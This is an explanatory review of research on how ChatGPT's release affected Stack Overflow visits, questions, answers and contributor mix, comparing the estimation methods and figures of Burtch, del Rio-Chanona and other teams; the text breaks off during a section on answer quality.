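# Gordon Burtch's findings on Stack Overflow and related studies of generative AI and knowledge platforms

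## Stack Overflow before ChatGPT, and how an effect can be estimated

Stack Overflow is a public question-and-answer website for programmers. Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched it in September 2008, and it became the flagship of Stack Exchange, a network of nearly 180 communities on subjects from cooking to mathematics. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes answers to questions. Programmers could now ask ChatGPT questions they used to ask each other, and within months activity on Stack Overflow had dropped sharply.

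*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024), from Gordon Burtch's team at Boston University, gave one of the first estimates of how much of the drop in Stack Overflow activity ChatGPT caused. The team measured visits to the site and questions posted there. At about the same time, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) counted questions and answers together and compared them with those on other sites. Both teams faced the difficulty that Stack Overflow had been shrinking for years before ChatGPT existed.

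### How the site works

A user posts a question about a specific programming problem and other users post answers. The asker can mark one answer as accepted to show that it solved the problem. Every question has one to five tags, as Today Software Magazine's *The StackExchange Network* explains. Tags are labels for a question's topic, such as "python", and researchers can use them to follow a single programming language over time.

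Registered users vote posts up or down. Researchers use a post's score, its upvotes minus its downvotes, as a rough measure of quality. Each upvote also adds ten points to the author's reputation, and each downvote subtracts two. Users gain privileges as their reputation grows. For example, someone with 2,000 points can edit any post on the site.

Experienced users can also vote to close a question. In *The War of the Closes* (2013), Stack Overflow revised the grounds for closure: the question is too broad, unclear, mostly a matter of opinion, off topic, or a duplicate of one that already has an answer. Nobody can answer a closed question, but its author can edit it. Under the 2013 rules, an edit within five days sends the question to other users, who may reopen it. The company admitted that under the earlier rules closed questions were almost never edited and reopened, and that closure "feels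 like a personal attack" to the person who asked.

This strictness followed from the site's purpose. Skeet (2018), in *Stack Overflow Culture*, quotes the site's introductory page, which invites users to help build "a library of detailed answers to every question about programming". An earlier company post, *The Wikipedia of Long Tail Programming Questions* (Stack Overflow, 2011), contrasts the site with Usenet, the discussion groups of the pre-web internet. Newcomers to Usenet could not search old threads, so they asked the same beginner questions repeatedly until the experts got bored and left. The company estimated that hundreds or thousands of people would later read each exchange on Stack Overflow.

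### The archive as a digital public good

Economists are interested in the site because of those later readers. A digital public good is online information that anyone can use without using it up or shutting others out. Stack Overflow's archive fits this definition because it is free to read, one person's reading leaves it intact for others, and an open licence lets anyone copy the posts with credit. Stack Exchange has also published the posts in bulk and runs the Data Explorer, a public database query tool that is the source of most published question counts.

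Stack Overflow's large body of open text, sorted by topic and graded by votes, is well suited to training LLMs. Burtch and colleagues write that online communities like it have been a key source of training data for many of the most popular models, including OpenAI's. In 2024 the company behind Stack Overflow signed a partnership with OpenAI to improve its models, according to Futurism's *Stack Underflow*.

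ChatGPT competes with one of the sources it was trained on. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point to an older version of this problem, the "paradox of re-use", in which Wikipedia supplies summaries for Google's search results that give people less reason to visit Wikipedia. With ChatGPT, the exchange also stays private, so it adds nothing to the shared archive. Contributors may lose something too, because a record of good answers on Stack Overflow is a valuable signal to employers.

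### The decline from 2014 to 2022

Monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell 47%, from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014 to 109,120 in November 2022. These figures come from the Data Explorer, as reported in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), and exclude deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall was probably somewhat steeper.

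Weekly posts, meaning questions and answers together, also fell before ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report roughly 110,000 a week in 2016 and 60,000 in 2022, with the weekly count falling by about 7,000 each year. These figures are consistent with the November 2022 question count, which works out at about 25,000 a week and would leave around 35,000 answers. The studies do not all use the same measure, and a percentage fall in posts is a different quantity from a percentage fall in questions.

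The decline was uneven. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates its start to 2014, about when moderators began to close questions faster. Activity jumped in March 2020, when lockdowns sent programmers home, away from colleagues they could ask. From June 2020 it fell faster than before. The reasons for the drop in questions during those years are still disputed.

Before ChatGPT, Stack Overflow's weekly posts were already falling by 7,000 a year from a base of 60,000 to 70,000, or about a tenth annually. Attributing the whole difference between spring 2022 and spring 2023 to ChatGPT would therefore overstate its effect by including this existing decline. Shorter comparisons can be distorted by the holidays, because ChatGPT came out less than four weeks before Christmas, when programmers ask fewer questions anyway.

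### The release and the ban

ChatGPT was free to use from the first day. The first sample conversation in OpenAI's announcement (2022) begins with a user pasting in code, saying that it does not work as expected and asking how to fix it. Stack Overflow users would probably have voted to close a question that vague. OpenAI also warned in the announcement that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible-sounding but wrong answers.

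Such answers soon appeared on Stack Overflow. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) records that the site banned them on 5 December 2022, five days after the release. In a statement that appears in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, the moderators gave inaccuracy as the main reason. They said that too few of the answers were correct, though "they typically look like they might be good", and that people could produce them faster than volunteers could check them. Users who broke the rule faced sanctions even if their posts were otherwise acceptable. The moderators called the policy temporary, but it was still in force at the start of 2026.

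Weekly data include at most one week when ChatGPT was available and the ban was not yet in place, so either could in principle explain a fall in activity after early December 2022. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the ban, found fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow afterwards, but ChatGPT's release alone could have produced the same pattern.

Other Stack Exchange communities offer a cleaner test, because they adopted bans on different dates or not at all while ChatGPT was available to everyone. Eighteen had adopted bans by April 2023. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) compared them with communities that had no ban and found that questions rose by about 13% after a ban. All of the increase came from communities outside science and technology, and they detected no change in technical ones.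 Stack Overflow cannot have been in their matched sample, because the busiest community in it received only about 525 questions in its busiest week. Even so, the result makes it less likely that Stack Overflow's ban drove away many of the people asking questions.

Public data leave out deleted posts, so answer counts exclude machine-written answers that moderators removed. Any that moderators missed were still counted, which raised the total while human posting fell.

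### Difference-in-differences

To measure ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened on the site if ChatGPT had not been released. They cannot observe this directly, so they usually estimate it from a comparison group that ChatGPT did not reach, or reached less.

Difference-in-differences takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. Suppose a site falls from 100 questions a day to 70, while a similar site whose users have no access to ChatGPT falls from 100 to 90. A before-and-after comparison of the first site gives a drop of 30%. But the second site's decline suggests that the first would have fallen to 90 anyway, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is a loss of 20 questions a day, or about 22% of the expected 90.

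Most of the argument is over what to compare Stack Overflow with. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used four other sites. They chose the Russian-language Stack Overflow and its Chinese counterpart, Segmentfault, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and two mathematics sites because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics at the time. Burtch and colleagues instead compared Stack Overflow's 50 most popular tags from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with the same tags a year earlier. This removes the effects of the Christmas lull, which occurs in both winters, and of any steady decline. If the decline was already accelerating, however, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would wrongly include the extra loss.

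Either way, the estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that the two groups would have changed in step without ChatGPT. Researchers cannot test this directly, since it concerns events that never happened, but they can look for signs that it is wrong, for example by checking whether the groups moved together in the weeks before the release. They can also run a placebo test. Liu, who studied the vocabulary of answers on 170 sister sites, pretended that ChatGPT had come out in December 2021 and looked for an effect at that date, when there should be none.

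The assumption fails if the two sides would have followed different trends anyway. If the site in the example had been on course to fall to 80 by itself, the true effect would be 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, but the method would still give 22%. The assumption also fails if an event affects only one side. The ban may be one such event, and Burtch and colleagues name another, a large rival community that happened to open in the same weeks. On the comparison side, Russia's invasion of Ukraine visibly affected the 2022 counts.

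The estimate is also biased if ChatGPT affects the comparison group. People in Russia and China can reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. If the comparison site would have stood at 95 rather than 90 without such access, the true effect is 25 out of 95, about 26%, and the estimate of 22% is too small. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their figure a lower bound for this reason, which is fair provided the trends were parallel to begin with. The estimate would be too large if people who give up on the affected site took their questions to the comparison site.

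Real sites also differ enormously in size. The same team's data hold 58 million posts from Stack Overflow and about 300,000 from Math Overflow, a site for research mathematicians, so a loss of one tenth at each means very different numbers of posts. Taking the logarithm of every count solves this, because equal proportions become equal distances. The regression is then

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + b × treated

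where "treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow after the release and 0 otherwise. The site effect absorbs lasting differences in size, and the week effect absorbs whatever moved all the sites at once. What remains is b, the difference in differences on the log scale. Raising e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power b gives the ratio of actual to expected posts, so the percentage fall is 1 − e^b.

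In the invented example, b is log(70/100) − log(90/100), or −0.251. Since e^−0.251 is 0.778, the fall is again 22%. The same conversion turns the coefficient of −0.163 that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues obtained into a fall of 15%. Researchers often skip the conversion and read b directly as a percentage. Ma and colleagues, for instance, report a coefficient of 0.130 as a 13% rise, though the exact figure is 13.9%. This shortcut is accurate enough when b is small, but a b of −1 means a fall of 63%, not 100%.

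### Synthetic control

When no single comparison site follows the same trend as the affected site, researchers can use synthetic control. This method takes a weighted average of data from several unaffected sites, chosen so that it tracks the affected site before the event. After the event, the average serves as an estimate of what would have happened to the affected site without it.

Suppose the affected site records 100, 96 and 92 questions a day in the three months before an event. Over the same months, site A records 100, 90 and 80, and site B stays at 100. Neither site is a good match alone, but a mix of 40% A and 60% B gives exactly 100, 96 and 92. After the event, A records 75 and B records 95, so the mix predicts 87 for the affected site. If the affected site actually records 70, it is about 20% below its counterfactual.

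Burtch and colleagues applied a version of this method to Stack Overflow visits, using daily traffic to the 1,000 most popular websites. Their data began in September 2022, so they had about 90 days of data from before ChatGPT's release to fit the weights. With so many sites and so few days, some mix of sites will match Stack Overflow's past traffic almost perfectly by chance but fail to predict its later traffic. They therefore chose the weights with LASSO, a regression technique that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero.

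A close match before the release supports the prediction but does not prove it accurate. The popular websites in the mix may themselves have gained or lost visitors because of ChatGPT, which would distort the prediction. The fitting period also did not include Christmas. If visits to a programmers' site drop more over the holidays than visits to the mix, part of the gap in late December is due to the season rather than ChatGPT. Only the weeks from mid-January onwards avoid this uncertainty.

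## The first estimates of the fall in visits and posts, 2023 to 2024

### Visits to the site

Burtch and colleagues estimated that by late March 2023 Stack Overflow was getting about a million fewer visits a day than it would have had without ChatGPT. They based the estimate on a synthetic control built from the traffic of other popular websites. Their published article equates the drop to about 12% of the site's daily traffic just before ChatGPT's release. Their column in Communications of the ACM also gives 12%, but in a 2024 talk they put it at about 15%.

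Public traffic figures fit the 12% estimate better than the 15% one. VentureBeat reported 258 million visits in March 2023, or about 8.3 million a day. Adding back the lost million daily visits gives 9.3 million, which makes the loss about 11%. For a loss of one million to be 15%, the site would have had to start with about 6.7 million daily visits, fewer than it was still getting in March.

The visits data came from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, and its report *Stack Overflow is ChatGPT Casualty* allows a rougher check. Traffic in March 2023 was 13.9% lower than a year before, but since January 2022 it had already averaged 6% below its level a year earlier. If that decline had simply continued, only about 8 percentage points of the March fall would be new. Similarweb linked part of the older decline to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on an OpenAI model and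 writes code inside the programmer's editor. Visits to Copilot's free-trial page more than tripled between February and March 2023. The synthetic control cannot separate the effects of the two products, so its estimate of losses to ChatGPT includes programmers who left for Copilot that winter.

In August 2023, Stack Overflow (2023) reported a much smaller fall, with traffic that year averaging about 5% less than in 2022. It was responding to charts on social media that seemed to show traffic down by 35% or 50%. It explained that the charts used outdated data, because the site had changed how it measured visitors in May and again in September 2022. It did report a fall of about 14% in April, which it thought was likely due to developers trying GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in March. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?* put the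 fall at 35% even after allowing for a change in Google Analytics, but engineers at the company said they saw nothing so dramatic internally.

The 5% is a change from one year to the next and the 12% is a shortfall against a counterfactual, but this difference does not reconcile them. If traffic in 2023 was 5% below its 2022 level and also 12% below the counterfactual, it would have risen by about 8% without ChatGPT, even though the site had been losing visitors for a year. It seems more likely that the two sets of data are inconsistent. Similarweb estimates traffic from outside. The company can count its own visitors, but it had changed its method partway through 2022 and had a commercial reason to prefer a small figure for the decline. Visits clearly fell in early 2023, but it is uncertain how much of the fall ChatGPT caused.

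### Questions in the 50 most popular tags

For questions, Burtch's team compared the winter of ChatGPT's release with the winter before. Their 2023 working paper, Burtch, Lee and Chen, in *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement*, gives the regression, which in simplified notation is

questions = tag effect + a × treat + c × post + b × (treat × post)

The variable "treat" equals 1 in the winter of 2022–23 and 0 in the winter before, and "post" equals 1 in the weeks after 30 November in both winters. The coefficient b measures how much further the number of questions fell after that date in the winter when ChatGPT came out than in the winter before.

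The team has given several figures for the fall. It was about 18% over four months in the working paper, about 15% in the talk, and "more than 10%" per topic in the column. The main text of the published article shows the fall on a graph but gives no percentage.

The absolute numbers differ more. The working paper reports a loss of roughly 20 questions per topic each week, but the talk puts it at about 150. The larger number is more plausible. If 20 questions were 18% of the total, the average topic would have had about 110 questions a week, and all 50 topics together about 5,600. Python alone averaged about 2,500 a week between late 2020 and late 2025, based on the count in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The working paper probably gives a daily figure as a weekly one, since 20 questions a day is 140 a week.

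These averages also describe popular tags rather than the whole site. A question counts once for each of the 50 tags it has, so a question with none of them does not count. Burtch and colleagues found larger falls in very popular topics than in less popular ones, so the fall across the whole site was probably somewhat smaller.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this result as a decrease of roughly 20% in posting activity within 15 weeks, which Burtch's team found using synthetic control. In the published article, however, the team used synthetic control only for visits. They estimated the fall in questions from the year-earlier comparison and checked it with matrix completion, which uses patterns across topics and weeks to estimate what the values would have been without ChatGPT. The 20% may be the working paper's 18% rounded up, or a reading of the last weeks on the graph. Either way,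 it covers only questions in popular tags, not answers.

### Posts compared with four other sites

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the logarithmic regression from the previous section on weekly counts from January 2022 to May 2023, covering 48 weeks before the release and 25 after. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the two foreign-language programming sites and the two mathematics sites. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is about 5% to 24%.

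Questions alone fell by 10%, but this estimate is only marginally significant, with an interval from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 1%. Posts as a whole fell by 15%. Since there were about 25,000 questions and 35,000 answers a week at the start, these two percentages imply that answers fell by nearly a fifth. Answers fell even though *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution* found that people who used generative AI tended to post more answers each.

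The team also estimated the effect separately for each week. These estimates show a steady decline that starts about eight weeks after the release and levels off at around 25% by the end of April 2023, when traffic to ChatGPT peaked.

An earlier version of the study made different analytical choices and found similar results. The preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023), used data starting in 2019 and gave each site its own linear trend. It estimated that posts fell by 15.6%, almost the same as in the published version. It reported a 12% fall in questions, compared with 10% in the published version, but its coefficient of −0.112 converts to 10.6%, which is closer to the later figure.

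The raw counts fell further than any of these averages. Weekly posts dropped from around 60,000 to 40,000 within six months, a fall of 33%. If weekly posts had kept falling by 7,000 a year, as they had before, they would have been at about 56,500, so the actual figure was 29% below the trend. The drop equals just under three years of the earlier decline, though Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call it "more than 5 years worth". They may have meant the rate of decline, which was nearly six times the earlier rate.

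Posts fell by 33% in raw terms but by 25% relative to the comparison sites, which implies that posts on those sites also fell, by roughly a tenth. Some of that decline could be seasonal, and some could be ChatGPT's effect on those sites.

The same team also looked for the effect in individual programmers, using Stack Overflow's May 2023 survey of 89,184 developers. They compared ChatGPT users with non-users of the same age, experience, job and programming language. The users were 0.8 percentage points (2.7% in relative terms) less likely to contribute to Stack Overflow every week, a much smaller difference than a 25% fall in posts. The team points out that Stack Overflow recruited respondents mostly through its own channels, so people who had drifted away from the site because of ChatGPT were less likely to take part. The survey was also taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show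 whether anyone changed their behaviour.

### Why the percentages differ

A third group published two very different estimates of the average fall in questions across the site. Xue, Wang and colleagues' 2023 conference paper, *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer*, estimated that ChatGPT reduced questions by only 2.6%. The later journal version, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, used several research designs and put the average fall at 14.09%, growing to 27.88% by May 2023. The abstracts do not explain the change. Both figures are averages for the same outcome, so the fivefold difference must come from the design or the data. The close match between 14.09% and other teams' results is therefore weaker support than it looks.

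A simple count gives a similar number. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) covers 674,425 questions from the five months before the release and 578,115 from the five months after, a fall of 14%. That fall includes the Christmas lull and the site's existing decline, so it is close to the causal estimates partly by chance.

| Study | Outcome | Compared with | Data until | Average fall | Fall at the end |
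|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | Visits | Weighted mix of popular websites | March 2023 | Not given | 12% (15% in the talk) |
| Burtch and colleagues, working paper | Questions, 50 popular tags | Same tags a year earlier | Mid-March 2023 | 18% | Not given |
| Burtch and colleagues, talk | Questions, 50 popular tags | Same tags a year earlier | Mid-March 2023 | 15% | Not given |
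| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions and answers | Four other sites | May 2023 | 15% | 25% (end of April) |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions | Four other sites | May 2023 | 10% | Not given |
| *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* | Questions | Several designs | May 2023 | 14.09% | 27.88% |
| *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* | Questions | Previous five months | April 2023 | 14% | Not given |

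Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing one study's average with another's end-point. If an effect grows steadily from zero, its average is half its final size, and the average fall in questions, 14.09%, is almost exactly half the final fall of 27.88%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' average is more than half their end-point, as expected if the effect levelled off before the data ended. The two end-points are close, at 25% for posts and 28% for questions.

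The averages for questions alone run from 10% to 18%. All of them fall within the wide interval around del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' 10%, so the studies do not contradict each other statistically. But Burtch's data stop in mid-March, before the effect had reached its full size, so that team's average should be the smallest of the three, and it is instead the largest. The focus on popular tags and the choice of comparison group probably each explain part of the difference.

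Quinn and Gutt (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, attribute the fall in questions across Stack Exchange mainly to casual users. Their estimate of about 18.2% is for that group, not for Stack Overflow as a whole.

### Weaknesses of the two comparisons

Comparing with the year before does not remove the effects of other changes specific to the winter of 2022–23. Stack Overflow had banned ChatGPT-generated answers and Copilot was spreading, so Burtch's estimate of ChatGPT's effect includes any questions lost to either. The invasion of Ukraine could bias the result the other way. If programmers asked fewer questions in the first weeks of the war, which fall in the earlier year, the estimate is too small.

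Burtch's team found no significant difference between the two winters in October and November, before the release. This supports the comparison, though two months is a short time to detect an accelerating decline. They also found no fall in the same comparison for Reddit's programming forums, which counts against a general slump in programming that winter.

Any event that affected only Stack Overflow could distort Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' estimate, and one affected site and four comparison sites are too few for such effects to average out. The team grouped its standard errors by month, which allows for shocks that all the sites shared in a given month but not for a lasting problem at one of them. The intervals above therefore probably understate the uncertainty. However, the result held when the team left out the Russian and Chinese sites, so it does not depend on how well those countries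 kept ChatGPT out.

The team called 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT also affected the comparison sites. That effect grew with time, so they could not extend the analysis past May 2023. Other LLMs as good as ChatGPT or better soon appeared, including some that people in Russia and China could use, and LLMs became much better at mathematics. These changes exposed all four comparison sites to LLMs, whose effect the sites were supposed to help measure.

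If LLMs had cut posts by 50% on Stack Overflow and by 30% on the comparison sites, for example, the method would give a fall of only 29%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore give only raw counts for the following year. Weekly posts had fallen to 30,000 by May 2024, half the level of May 2022, but the decline was slower after May 2023 than in the first six months.

### Differences between programming languages

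Both teams found larger falls for languages with more public code, which LLMs could have learned from. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied 69 tags that they could match to languages on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The comparison sites use different tags, so the team measured how much each tag's trend steepened after the release, after adjusting for seasonal patterns. Python and JavaScript had some of the largest falls. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's tool for running computations on graphics cards, rose slightly, but not significantly. The team attributes this rise to growing interest in AI.

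Languages with more public code on GitHub tended to have larger falls. The correlation between a language's number of GitHub repositories (coding projects) and its estimated effect was −0.45, so the amount of code accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between languages. The team found no clear relationship between the estimated effect and the salaries of the developers who use each language.

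Part of this correlation may come from how the team measured the falls. They expressed each tag's change in standard deviations of its earlier weekly count, and small counts vary more in proportion than large ones. A tag that averages 25 posts a week varies by about 5 by chance alone, and one that averages 2,500 varies by about 50. A 20% fall is therefore one standard deviation for the small tag and ten for the large one. Trends and seasons add to the variation in real tags, so the distortion would be milder, but it would still make the falls in popular languages look larger.

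Other measures avoid this problem and give similar results. Han and colleagues found that the most common fifth of tags made up a smaller share of Python questions after ChatGPT's release, while the rarest fifth made up a larger share. Across 30 languages, they also found steeper declines for languages that had more questions before the release. Their fit corresponds to a correlation of about −0.48, close to the earlier −0.45, even though they used past questions rather than GitHub repositories and followed the site for three years.

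*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) summarises a 2023 study by Gallea with a similar result for two data analysis languages: questions about Python fell relative to questions about R. Burtch's team lists both among the languages that lost more, so Gallea's comparison would measure only how much more Python lost than R.

Burtch and colleagues found large falls for Python, CSS, SQL and pandas, a Python library for handling data, and little change for Spring, Docker, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Their column describes this as a difference between open-source and proprietary tools. That description fits Azure but not Spring, a framework for business software whose code is public.

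Their article's explanation is more convincing. A question about sorting a list in Python usually contains everything needed to answer it. A question about Spring often depends on a company's own servers and private code, which ChatGPT had never seen and which the asker may not be able to paste in. This would make some tags fall further than others even if ChatGPT had learned from equal amounts of code about each. Burtch's team found a rough correlation between the size of the falls and the number of GitHub repositories, but popular languages may also attract more of the short, self-contained questions that a chatbot handles well. The effect of training data therefore can't be separated from the effect of question type using these correlations alone.

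## Who stopped posting, and whether quality changed

The fall in posts would matter less if ChatGPT had only replaced beginners' questions that the archive already answered. The two main teams appear to disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch and colleagues concluded that newer users left, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time posters fell least.

### New accounts and first-time posters

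Burtch's team measured the age of the account that posted each question. The average age began to rise shortly after ChatGPT's release, compared with the previous winter. The team inferred that people with newer accounts had become less likely to take part, but their article gives no separate count of questions from new accounts.

Del Rio-Chanona's team instead grouped posts by how many the author had already made. They estimated how much posting fell in each group relative to three of their comparison sites, leaving out the Chinese one because they had no data on its users' experience.

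| Author's earlier posts | Coefficient | Fall in posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.083 | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | −0.245 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | −0.254 | 22% |
| More than 100 | −0.168 | 15% |

The gap between first-time posters and the next group is about 2.5 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so chance alone probably does not explain it.

But Burtch's team defines "new" by the age of the account, while del Rio-Chanona's defines it by how many times the person has posted. Someone who opened an account in 2015 and first posted in 2023 is new only by del Rio-Chanona's measure, and someone who joined in January 2023 and had posted 15 times by March is new only by Burtch's.

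The same behaviour can produce both results. Suppose a student joins in January 2023, asks one question, and takes the next five to ChatGPT. The number of first posts is the same as it would be without ChatGPT, because each account can make only one. The group with 1 to 10 earlier posts asks five fewer questions. Burtch's data include one question from a new account instead of six, which raises the average account age.

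Burtch's team also looked only at people asking questions, while the percentages in the table cover answers too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that users with 1 to 10 earlier posts cut their questions and answers about equally, while more experienced users mainly cut their answers. Established users therefore kept more of their share of questions than of answers, which would also push up the average account age of askers. The team suggests that experts answered less because fewer people would see their work, but a simpler explanation is that there were fewer questions to answer.

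Some of the rise in account age could also be a composition effect, in which an average changes because the mix of participants changes, even if no one behaves differently. Burtch and colleagues note in the slides from their 2024 talk that this regression does not adjust for topic. Python lost more questions than Docker, so if Python askers tend to have newer accounts, the average account age would rise even if new and old accounts left each topic at the same rate.

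Del Rio-Chanona's team considered the disagreement unresolved and called for more research on it, because a site needs new users to survive. They also warned that the new users might later post less, as the inexperienced ones had.

### Later evidence on who left

*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports larger effects among inexperienced users, and significant declines in new users and in user retention. The lower retention fits the example of the student who asks once and does not return. *Engagement or Entanglement?*, which uses data from a leading question-and-answer community, also found that users with less expertise posted fewer questions and answers.

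Quinn and Gutt attributed the fall in questions across Stack Exchange mainly to casual users. They sorted users into casual, intensive and top groups by how often each had asked questions, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where both work. Questions from intensive and top users fell less. A programmer who had answered a thousand questions but asked only two would presumably count as casual, so this result does not show that beginners left. The researchers suggest that casual users mainly want quick answers, while committed users value the community.

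Experts may have left later than other contributors. Kenny Ching of Auckland Business School followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months for a working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), less established contributors tended to leave first, but departures among high-reputation users sped up after 2022 and steadily closed the gap. This fits del Rio-Chanona's results, in which experts' posts fell less than the middle groups' in the first six months.

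Ching attributes the departures to "signal compression", meaning that when anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with AI, real expertise stands out less and experts have less reason to show it. Data on who left cannot confirm that motive. High-reputation users earn most of their points by answering questions, so the fall in questions gave them less to do whether or not their answers still stood out. If Ching followed a fixed group, the gap could also have narrowed partly because the least committed newcomers left early and the more loyal ones remained. That would explain why departures did not speed up among less established users, but not why they did among high-reputation users.

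### Whether questions became harder

If people took their easy questions to ChatGPT, the ones left on Stack Overflow should be harder on average. Burtch and colleagues tested this by measuring how often words of six or more letters appeared in questions, and found a rise after ChatGPT's release. They acknowledge that word length is a limited measure of complexity. "Python", "string" and "return" count as long words. The slides describe the measure as a count of long words per question, in which case it would also rise if questions became longer.

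Questions became longer after ChatGPT's release. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) covers about six million posts from the end of May 2021 to the end of May 2023. The average question had been stable at around 39 lines, including code, and reached about 43.5 lines six months after the release. Answers grew from about 20.5 lines to 22. The study compared these changes with the year before and found that the effect on questions lasted the whole six months. Code examples also became longer in questions about Python, Java and web development.

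The researchers in the same study tried to measure difficulty directly. They trained a classifier on 2,360 programming exercises from LeetCode, a practice site that labels each exercise easy, medium or hard, and used it to rate Stack Overflow questions. The average probability that a question was of medium difficulty rose, mostly offset by a fall in the probability that it was easy. The probability that it was hard did not clearly change.

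The shift was small. By May 2023, the effect on the medium-difficulty rating was 4% of a standard deviation for Python, 7% for web development and 11% for Java. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, even a Java question affected by the change would outscore an unaffected one only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

It is also unclear how well the classifier recognises difficulty. It scored about 0.95 out of 1 in a test on LeetCode exercises, but each exercise appeared four times in the data, with solutions in four programming languages. If the researchers split these examples at random, 99% of the test examples had another version of the same exercise in the training data. The classifier could then have scored well by recognising exercises from its training data. LeetCode exercises are also self-contained puzzles with working solutions, whereas Stack Overflow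 questions often involve broken code or configuration problems.

*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* also analyzes Python topics separately, without using the difficulty ratings. Questions about basic data structures fell from 17.8% of the total in the six months before the release to 13.0% in the six months after. Questions about object-oriented programming and graphical interfaces, which courses usually teach later, rose from 14.0% to 20.1%. The researchers grouped the questions separately for each period, so the categories may not match exactly, but the change is in the expected direction.

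Quinn and Gutt found that casual users' questions became more complex and more novel, while those of intensive and top users did not. This fits their view that casual users saved their harder questions for people. Neha Sharma of the Wharton School found that many routine coding questions moved to AI tools while more novel ones stayed on Stack Overflow, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*. The share of novel questions can rise even when their number falls. For example, if they go from 10% of 1,000 questions to 12% of 800, their number drops from 100 to 96.

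Based on these studies, questions probably became somewhat harder on average, though estimates of the increase differ. Most of it could come from easy questions disappearing rather than from people asking harder ones.

### Whether questions became better

Harder questions are not necessarily better, since a long question about one company's server settings may be difficult to answer but useful to almost nobody else.

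Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured quality by votes. They called a post good if its score was positive five weeks after it appeared, bad if negative and neutral if zero. The share of bad questions stayed flat, whereas it should have fallen if ChatGPT had mainly replaced bad questions. The share of good questions rose slightly for a short time at the expense of neutral ones. The researchers suggest that interest in new topics such as LLMs caused the rise. They also found no effect in a regression on the number of votes per post.

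Visits and questions fell by similar proportions in the first months, about 12% and 10%, so the number of potential voters per question probably changed little. This makes it unlikely that a shrinking audience hid an improvement in quality by casting fewer votes.

*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* also found no consistent effect on scores, but its evidence on this point is weaker because older posts had more time to collect votes. Its data come from archives that run to March 2024, so a question from May 2022 would have had about 22 months, and one from May 2023 only ten. Measuring every post's score five weeks after posting avoids this problem.

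Xue and colleagues, who produced the third estimate of the fall in questions, changed their conclusion about quality. In their 2023 conference paper, they found that questions had become longer, less readable and more sophisticated, but that their scores had not changed significantly, and concluded that quality had not improved. The later journal version, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, reports a substantial increase in average quality and gives two reasons. Simple questions and those of middling or low quality were more likely to disappear, which is a composition effect. The remaining questions also improved, which it attributes to ChatGPT saving askers time on searching.

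The second reason is harder to establish because separating it from the first requires estimating how good the questions that were never posted would have been. People who still used Stack Overflow may also have been more careful to begin with.

*Engagement or Entanglement?* also reports better and more complex questions, and more visits to such posts. Its results and those of the journal article conflict with the flat vote shares unless their quality measures capture something that votes do not. Del Rio-Chanona's evidence most directly reflects how Stack Overflow's own users judged quality, and it shows little change.

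### Whether answers became worse

Burtch's team has said that answers became worse, but has given different reasons. In the 2023 working paper, Burtch and colleagues estimated the chance that an answer with at least one vote had more downvotes than upvotes. Over the four months after the release, that chance rose by about 2 percentage points on average, and by about 10 points by the end.

The working paper suggested that people were posting ChatGPT's answers on subjects it handled badly. The topics whose question counts had fallen least, such as Azure, Docker and Excel, had the largest increases in downvoted answers. Python and JavaScript, which had lost many questions, had little or no increase.

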